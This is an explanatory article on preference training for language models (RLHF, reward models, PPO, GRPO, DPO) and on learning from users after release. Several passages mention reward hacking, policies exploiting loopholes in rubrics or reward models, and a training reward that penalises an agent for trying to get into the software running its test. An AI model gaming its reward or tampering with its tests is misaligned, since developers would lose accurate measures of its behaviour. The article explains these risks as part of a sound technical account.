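# Human feedback for language models: preference training before release and learning from users after release

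## What human feedback is and when it reaches a language model

Human feedback is any judgment by a person about a language model's output that developers record and can use to change the model. Before release, developers pay people to compare answers and then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After release, users provide deployment feedback when they press rating buttons, correct mistakes, rephrase their requests or give up. Developers may use this feedback in later training, use it only to measure how the product is doing, or ignore it.

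### From text prediction to a chat product

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes the mechanism: the model works on tokens, which are chunks of words, predicts the next token from the ones before it, and repeats the step until it has a complete answer. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions or more of numbers that training adjusts. For a given prompt $x$, the weights fix a probability for every possible answer $y$. Researchers write this as $\pi(y \mid x)$ and call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that maps situations to actions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

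$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Training affects a language model's answers indirectly, by changing its weights. This makes some answers more likely and others less likely, including answers to prompts that nobody involved in the training looked at.

The first version of ChatGPT went through all the usual stages. It began as a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which, according to OpenAI (2022), finished training early that year. That long first stage is pretraining, in which a model adjusts its weights to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The product is a base model, fluent but unreliable at doing what someone asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a nice example from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI base model. They asked it in French for a short story about a frog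 that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments. As a guess about what comes next on a page of school exercises, that is quite reasonable. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human judgments, started telling the story. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point, though they did not pick among the outputs.)

The further training, called fine-tuning, adjusts the same weights on a smaller, more targeted set of data. For ChatGPT, human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such judgments, then adjusted the chat model to score well on it, and repeated the process several times. For the largest InstructGPT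 model, fine-tuning used less than 2% as much computing as pretraining, yet it made the model write a story about a frog instead of more homework. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for the imitation stage and 60 for the preference stage, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3.

Developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. They can test a checkpoint, compare it with others, release it, or restore it if something goes wrong. Checkpoints also generate the answers that people judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a procedure in which a checkpoint already trained on examples generates two answers to each prompt, and a judge chooses between them.

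Release means putting a checkpoint into a product that other people can use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, asked users to report problems through the interface, and ran a contest with up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. Neither release nor a user's complaint changes the weights by itself. The model in service stays the same until the developer replaces it with another checkpoint.

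### Annotators and users

An annotator is a person whom a developer pays to judge model answers under written guidelines. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that partly measured how well they spotted harmful outputs. The researchers then trained the ones they chose, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models, so the annotators had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer had wanted.

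Collecting preference data has since become an industry. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, which covers practice up to 2026, describes contracts with specialist data companies, long instruction documents full of corner cases, and weekly deliveries, typically over six weeks. A contract of about $500,000 is considered small.

The guidelines given to annotators can affect how the finished model behaves. Someone asked InstructGPT what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it answered this way partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, but they did not test this explanation. Annotators' own preferences also affect the model. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

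Users, by contrast, bring their own tasks. Nobody recruits or instructs them, they rate answers only if they feel like it, and they bear the consequences of using an answer. A user who runs a piece of code or sends a letter may learn a week later that an answer that looked fine was wrong, by which time an annotator would have moved on to other comparisons.

Users know what they wanted, but that doesn't necessarily make them the better judges, because they have no common standard and many things can sway them. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, studied eBay shoppers who could give machine-translated product titles one to five stars. The shoppers had no instructions on what three stars meant, and the researchers could not rule out that they were rating the photograph, the product or the purchase. When three bilingual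 annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average scores showed no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). The annotators also agreed little with one another, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some people fall between the two groups. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. Those workers chose their own topics, as users do, but they were paid to judge the model. The word "user" can also cover parties who want different things. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, a company that builds an app on a language model may want the model to maximise time spent in the app. The people who open the app may not want that.

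### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a click on the thumbs-down button under an answer. Implicit feedback is a judgment that the developer infers from what a user says or does next. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who replies to a chatbot with "What are you talking about?" The person is clearly dissatisfied but hasn't rated anything.

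Implicit signals take no effort from the user, so a service can collect many of them, but someone has to interpret them. Explicit ratings need less interpretation, but they still need some. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT offered a choice between two answers with almost the same content, so a click on either one carries very little information. Some companies train on users' choices between answers, and others use them only to compare versions of a model.

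### Two meanings of "online"

In research on preference training, "online" usually describes where the judged answers come from. An offline method trains on a fixed set of comparisons. An online method samples new answers from the policy as it changes during training and collects new judgments on them. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes the two by whether new judgments can be requested during training. Online training need not involve the public. Bai and colleagues, for example, updated their models about once a week and "re-deployed" them to crowdworkers.

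Fresh answers matter because a reward model learns only from the behaviour in its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested this by gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same volley over and over. Answers produced by the same version of the model that is being updated are called on-policy data. Lambert notes that practitioners also use the term more loosely, to include answers from the same family of models.

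Engineers of large web services use "online" differently, to mean updating a system that is already serving the public. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* quotes ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, on a recommendation system for which "the training does not stop" at deployment. The system trains on users' live behaviour, and the version serving them receives new weights at intervals. The equivalent for a language model is deployment-time training, which repeatedly updates the model's weights on data from its own deployment.

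Training can be online in one sense but not the other. A laboratory can train online in the first sense without any users, and a company can train online in only the second sense by updating a live product from old logs.

### A short history

The systems in this history are obsolete, and their scores say little about current models. They matter because they established the methods.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Experiments in 2017 challenged that view. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true score. The Atari games took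 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no scoring rule, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, because the learned reward function scored the rest.

Researchers next applied human feedback to language. An earlier summarisation project had produced summaries that its annotators liked but its researchers thought poor. In response, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons in large offline batches and supervised annotators closely, until annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion weights to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten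 times the size that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Part of this advantage came from longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of it at a larger model size.

In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from summaries to instructions of almost any kind with InstructGPT, and annotators preferred its answers to GPT-3's. Anthropic published its own version a month later, and ChatGPT followed in November. ChatGPT's release did more than any paper to make RLHF widely known, as Lambert observes in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

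Separate work on learning directly from users predates chatbots. A 2018 eBay study compared explicit and implicit feedback for machine translation in one product. Training on shoppers' star ratings gave no improvement, and shuffling the ratings at random gave the same result. For implicit feedback, Kreutzer and colleagues took titles that shoppers had clicked after a search and rewarded translations that reused the search words. Translation quality rose from 28.4 to 34.5 on a standard scale, but most of that gain did not come from the feedback, since training on all the logged translations without the reward reached 34.4. The reward did improve the match with shoppers' vocabulary, from 63% to 68%. The team worked from stored logs, partly because a company wants to test an update before customers see it.

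Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated from a person's replies whether the conversation was going badly. If so, it apologised and asked what it should have said instead. They periodically retrained it on the answers and on the parts of conversations that had gone well. Its accuracy at picking the right reply from 20 candidates rose from 30.3% to 39.7% when it started with little training data, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with a lot. The people it talked to were crowdworkers instructed to chat naturally, although the paper's title describes the setting as "after deployment", so the result shows that the method can work with cooperative partners. Meta's BlenderBot 3 tried a similar idea in a public demonstration in 2022.

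Lambert reports that, as of 2026, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and the applications built on those models commonly collect ratings from users too. Nobody outside the companies that make the models knows how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from other AI models.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what follows if, say, people reward flattery and training optimizes strongly for their ratings, but finding out whether people do reward flattery requires observation. In experiments with paid annotators, researchers can hold the prompts fixed, vary the training and attribute the difference to it, although the people they study are doing a job. Some experiments on preference training use no people. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a much larger reward model replaces the human judges, which makes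 comparisons cheaper to collect but leaves open whether real judges would have chosen the same way. Simulated users extend this approach to whole conversations, with the same benefit and uncertainty, and let researchers look for harms that it would be wrong to inflict on real people.

Logged conversations record what people ask for when no researcher has set the task, but not how the same people would have reacted to a different model. An A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product, allows that comparison, at least for the outcomes the company chose to measure and for the length of the trial. The eBay stars suggest that a rating is not a direct measure of satisfaction. OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 showed that a bad update can pass a major developer's checks, but a single case doesn't show how often that happens. Laws, published test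 results and model documentation set out what a developer has promised or must do, which gives outsiders a standard for judging its conduct.

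## How preference training works

The steps of preference training are easy to follow in InstructGPT because its developers published most of the details. Like ChatGPT, InstructGPT learned to imitate example answers before it was trained on comparisons.

### Prompts, answers and comparisons

People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so annotators wrote the first training prompts themselves. They invented tasks, wrote instructions with a few worked examples, or turned the uses that customers had named on OpenAI's waiting list into prompts. Once an early version was available on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from what customers typed there. They removed near-duplicates, capped each customer at 200 prompts and stripped out personal information. They also kept each customer's prompts entirely in the training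 set or entirely in the test set, so that training on a customer's other prompts could not inflate the test results. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no single correct answer.

For each prompt, the model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward-model data gave at least about 200,000 comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

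Other developers show two answers and ask how strongly the annotator prefers one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, used by Anthropic, that forces a choice. As is common, Anthropic then discarded the strength of the preference in training and kept only which answer won. The choice is also relative, so the annotator may pick one of two answers to a maths question when both are wrong.

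When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, InstructGPT's annotators prioritized helpfulness in the training comparisons but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation priorities were the ones they really cared about, but using them in training would have required harder design decisions, which they left to later work.

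### From choices to scores

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. Annotators never supply this number, only choices, so the developer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score and that the scores fix how often people prefer one answer to another:

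$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

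The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so rewards of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 100 and 101. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions, even if the amount varies between prompts. Comparisons therefore cannot determine an answer's absolute reward, or whether an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by annotators averaged zero, but this was only a convention.

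To fit the reward model, the developer minimises a loss over the recorded comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scored 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if the chosen response scored 1 point lower. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss.

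Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. The gap measures how reliably people pick A, not how much better A is. If two answers differ only by a typo and nearly everyone picks the clean one, the gap will be large. If only a third of annotators notice a dangerous error in an answer and the rest prefer that answer, it gets the higher score.

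Bradley-Terry also ranks all the answers to a prompt on one line from worst to best, so it cannot represent a majority that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when people with different priorities vote, even if each person is consistent. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions an alternative from the theoretical literature that needs no scores. The goal is to find a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

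The reward model is usually a modified language model. The developer takes a fine-tuned model and replaces its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

To test whether such reward models had learned more than the habits of particular annotators, Ouyang and colleagues split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices were in the training data. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with one another. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot predict everyone's choice when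 people disagree.

### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply look for the policy with the highest expected reward. That policy would give the top-scoring answer to each prompt every time. It would also favour answers that the reward model overrates, and these are likeliest among answers unlike any that annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

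$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

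It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy among answers that the reward model can score accurately and to preserve variety.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Take one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The objective is

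$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

because $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The quantities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ are not probabilities, since they need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper policy, $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

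$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

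Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.6, because $e^0 = 1$. The second gets $0.4 \times e^{2}$, or about 2.96. Dividing by the total, 3.56, gives the second answer a probability of about 0.83. A larger $\beta$ makes the same reward count for less:

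| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the second answer | New probability of the first | New probability of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The value 0.83 is the best compromise at $\beta = 0.5$. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.4 and no penalty. Always choosing the second answer gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, which leaves 0.54. The formula's policy has an expected reward of 0.83 and a penalty of 0.20, which leaves 0.63.

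The formula also shows how training can exaggerate a preference. A reward gap of 1 between two responses corresponds to a 73% majority for the higher-scoring one, or odds of 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the policy's original odds of giving that response rather than the other by 2.7, and at $\beta = 0.5$ by the square of that, about 7.4. With a small $\beta$, a policy can become much more one-sided than the people whose choices trained it. The effect is the same whether the extra reward reflects a real preference or an error in the reward model, so this is one way that overoptimisation, a fall in quality from training too hard on a measured score, can begin.

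The trained model's probabilities also depend on the starting model. For an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million to become as likely as one that started near certainty, its reward must be higher by about $13.8\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$ that is a gap of about 7, far more than a few split votes would produce.

### Updating the policy from samples

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ answers of 100 tokens. Developers instead sample some answers and adjust the weights a little at a time, using a policy gradient:

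$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(R(y) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $R(y)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty for the sampled answer, $r(x, y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ makes that answer more likely. The update moves them in this direction if $R(y)$ is above the baseline $b$, and in the opposite direction if it is below. The difference $R(y) - b$ is called the advantage.

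The baseline makes individual updates far less noisy without changing the average update. The average stays the same because the answers' probabilities cannot all rise at once, so the baseline's effects cancel out. If the two answers in the worked example scored 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, their preference probabilities under Bradley-Terry would be the same. Ignoring the KL cost, each update without a baseline would make the sampled answer more likely, whichever it was, and the better answer would gain only slowly, through a small difference over many samples. With a baseline of 10.4, the policy's average reward, the worse answer has an advantage of −0.4 and the better one +0.6, so each sample moves the policy toward the better answer.

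Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO's baseline comes from a value model, a separate network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model, applied the KL penalty at each token, and used the reward model to score only the complete answer.

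PPO also limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Sampling is slow, so developers like to make several updates from the same batch, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote those answers. PPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the old policy sampled it, $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid \cdot)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid \cdot)$, and maximises

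$$\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \epsilon,\, 1 + \epsilon)\, A_t\Big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and the clip function holds the ratio between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$. Say $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with probability 0.10 appeared in a better-than-expected answer. Updates can raise its probability, but past 0.12 the objective is flat and the token provides no further push. In a worse-than-expected answer, the push stops once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The minimum leaves room for corrections. If updates for other tokens have made a good token less likely, the objective still pulls it back up.

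Clipping discourages large changes from the policy that generated the latest batch. Over hundreds of batches, small changes that never trigger the clip can still add up to a large one, so training also uses a KL penalty, which increases with the policy's total distance from the starting model.

Neither device prevented every side effect in InstructGPT, and the models got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing in updates that trained the models to predict pretraining text. Annotators liked the models' answers no less after this change.

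PPO is expensive, because the developer has to run the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model together. The value model can also be hard to train, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. In 2024, DeepSeek researchers introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

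$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The good answers are 0.75 above the mean and the bad ones are 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives each answer's advantage. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes filtering out prompts that the model already answers correctly every time, then training on 256 prompts per update, with 16 answers to each.

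A value model can assign different credit to different parts of an answer. The basic form of GRPO has no value model and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so training penalizes a sound opening paragraph for a mistake at the end. Still, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant choice for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

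Developers now vary the recipe. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training runs that compute the advantage as the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, and use no KL penalty. The case for the penalty is weaker there than in RLHF because those runs score agents against explicit task criteria. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as answers differ more from its training data. Explicit criteria don't have that weakness, although a policy may still learn to exploit loopholes in them.

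Once the policy has changed, the developer needs new comparisons because, as the Pong experiment showed, a reward model fitted to old behaviour can misjudge new behaviour. InstructGPT's developers could collect comparisons on their current best policy, use them to train a new reward model and then train a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons still came from the models trained only to imitate. Meta went further with Llama 2, collecting data in 14 stages according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

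### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, the policy's probabilities reveal that reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Write $c(y)$ for the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability, that is, its new probability divided by its old one. The reward gap between winner and loser is then $\beta \log\big(c(y_w)/c(y_l)\big)$, and putting this gap into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

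$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{c(y_w)}{c(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

This method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The two-answer example confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 0.5$, the second answer's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.83 and the first's fell from 0.6 to 0.17. If we divide each new probability by the old one and take logarithms, the results differ by about 2. Multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives 1, the reward gap that produced the changes.

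Each DPO update makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the policy gets the pair right. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO is appealing because it is practical. The developer needs only the policy, the starting model and a file of comparisons, with no reward model, value model or sampling during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure as much like ordinary supervised learning. DPO also avoids the risk that flaws in a reward model will spoil the later stages of training.

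In the original experiments, DPO did as well as PPO or better. OpenAI's GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in 36% of cases and PPO's in 26%.

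In one task, models had to write positive film reviews and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO reached higher rewards than PPO for the same KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier directly. Since PPO had better information in that case, its problem was evidently optimisation, and better tuning might have closed the gap. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and on dialogue the researchers found no prompt or sampling setting with which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training. The experiments showed that DPO works, but they are weak evidence for choosing it over reinforcement learning today.

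PPO and DPO are equivalent only in the best policy they can reach, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough comparisons. With a finite dataset, they can produce different policies, because PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers while DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. PPO can also train on prompts that nobody has annotated, as InstructGPT did with 31,000 prompts, whereas DPO needs a comparison for every prompt.

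A subtler problem is that the loss can fall even while the winning answer becomes less likely. The loss depends on how the winner's probability has changed relative to the loser's, so it still falls if the loser's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to answers outside the pair, which no annotator has judged.

Developers can also test a separate reward model, inspect the answers it overrates, use it to pick the best of several samples, or add its score to other rewards. DPO loses this flexibility because the reward exists only inside the policy. Developers can recover some of it by collecting new comparisons of the DPO-trained model's answers and running DPO again. Other researchers have devised related losses for single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes DPO as simpler but less flexible than online reinforcement learning.

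### Human preference among other rewards

That flexibility matters more now that human comparisons are only one source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF alongside two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, for instance against the known solution to a maths problem. With rubric rewards, an AI judge marks an answer against a list of criteria, and the developer combines the marks into one score. PPO and GRPO work with all three because they only need a number for each answer.

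R1-Zero, a reasoning model DeepSeek described in January 2025, was an early demonstration of training without a learned reward model. DeepSeek used GRPO with rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. It said a learned reward model "may suffer from reward hacking", as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes, meaning that the policy gets high scores in ways the designers did not intend. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This slightly reduced performance but made the model's writing more readable, which people prefer. The reward built this human preference into training as a rule, without annotators comparing responses.

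People make many decisions about what to reward and penalize when they design automatic scores. For example, the tool-use reward in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* starts from the share of required criteria that an agent has met. If the agent also causes a side effect that nobody requested, its reward cannot rise above zero, even if it completes the whole task. An attempt to get into the software running the test earns −0.25.

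*Nemotron 3 Super*, from April 2026, shows where human comparisons can fit into a model's training. NVIDIA first trained the model on 21 environments together, including maths, coding, safety and chat, because training on one at a time made it much worse at the others. The company then trained it on real software problems, with a reward based on whether its solution passed the project's tests. A separate RLHF stage came last, to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. The reward model trained on human preferences had also supplied scores during the first stage.

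That reward model, unlike InstructGPT's, is generative, meaning that it is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar model that reads the conversation and two candidate answers, discusses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. The developers compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt, which for 16 answers would mean 120 comparisons, too many for human annotators to keep up with during training. They also add a bonus for conciseness, subject to a quality condition. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which generative reward models handle unfamiliar answers better than traditional Bradley-Terry ones.

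The reward model for *Nemotron 3 Super* still learns from human preferences. Its training data include HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, some newer human comparisons, and votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from different models. Choices that people made while using other companies' models therefore help to train NVIDIA's model before its release. NVIDIA also gave the reward model written principles for topics such as safety and Nemotron's identity.

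DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), using rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check and the policy itself to judge the rest. The policy acts as a generative judge guided by rubrics, replacing conventional reward models that output a single number. Training improves the model's judging and answering together, and DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small, diverse set of human annotations. However, a misconception that affects the model's answers may also affect its judgments. Even with a separate judge, a rubric only approximates quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a judge that misapplies a criterion and a rubric that omits something important, and a policy can exploit either.

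Human preferences can also influence a model without being part of its final reward. For the chat examples in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), another company's model wrote several answers to each prompt, and NVIDIA's generative reward model picked the best for Ultra to imitate. NVIDIA later trained Ultra through on-policy distillation from more than ten specialised teacher models. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. DeepSeek-V4 also combines its specialists this way. The student can learn whatever a teacher learned from human comparisons, even though no annotator or reward model takes part in that stage.

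Developers attribute the most recent gains more to tasks than to algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls its optimisation procedure "unremarkable" and credits essentially all of its improvement to larger and more varied sets of tasks and environments that are easier to check. This is DeepSeek's own attribution, but it fits the broader move towards rewards that developers can produce in bulk.

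NVIDIA and DeepSeek release their models' weights and describe their training in unusual detail, so their practice may not be typical. Anthropic discloses much less. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes training towards the values in a written constitution. It also lists "preference selection" among the tasks crowd workers do to improve Anthropic's models, but gives no figure for how much their choices contribute.

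## How feedback from users in service becomes an update

Developers can use feedback from users in several ways, which the table lists from the least direct to the most direct.

| Use of feedback | When a mistake takes effect | Whom it reaches | How the developer undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring quality only | When staff act on a misleading figure | Everyone who gets the resulting change | Correct the analysis and reverse the decision |
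| Training the next release | At release, often weeks or months later | All users of the new version | Restore the old checkpoint and remove the bad data |
| Updating the weights from live traffic | Within hours or days | All users of the live version | Restore an earlier checkpoint and discard data collected since |
| Adapting to one user | From the next message or conversation | That user | Delete the stored note or reset the user's adapter |

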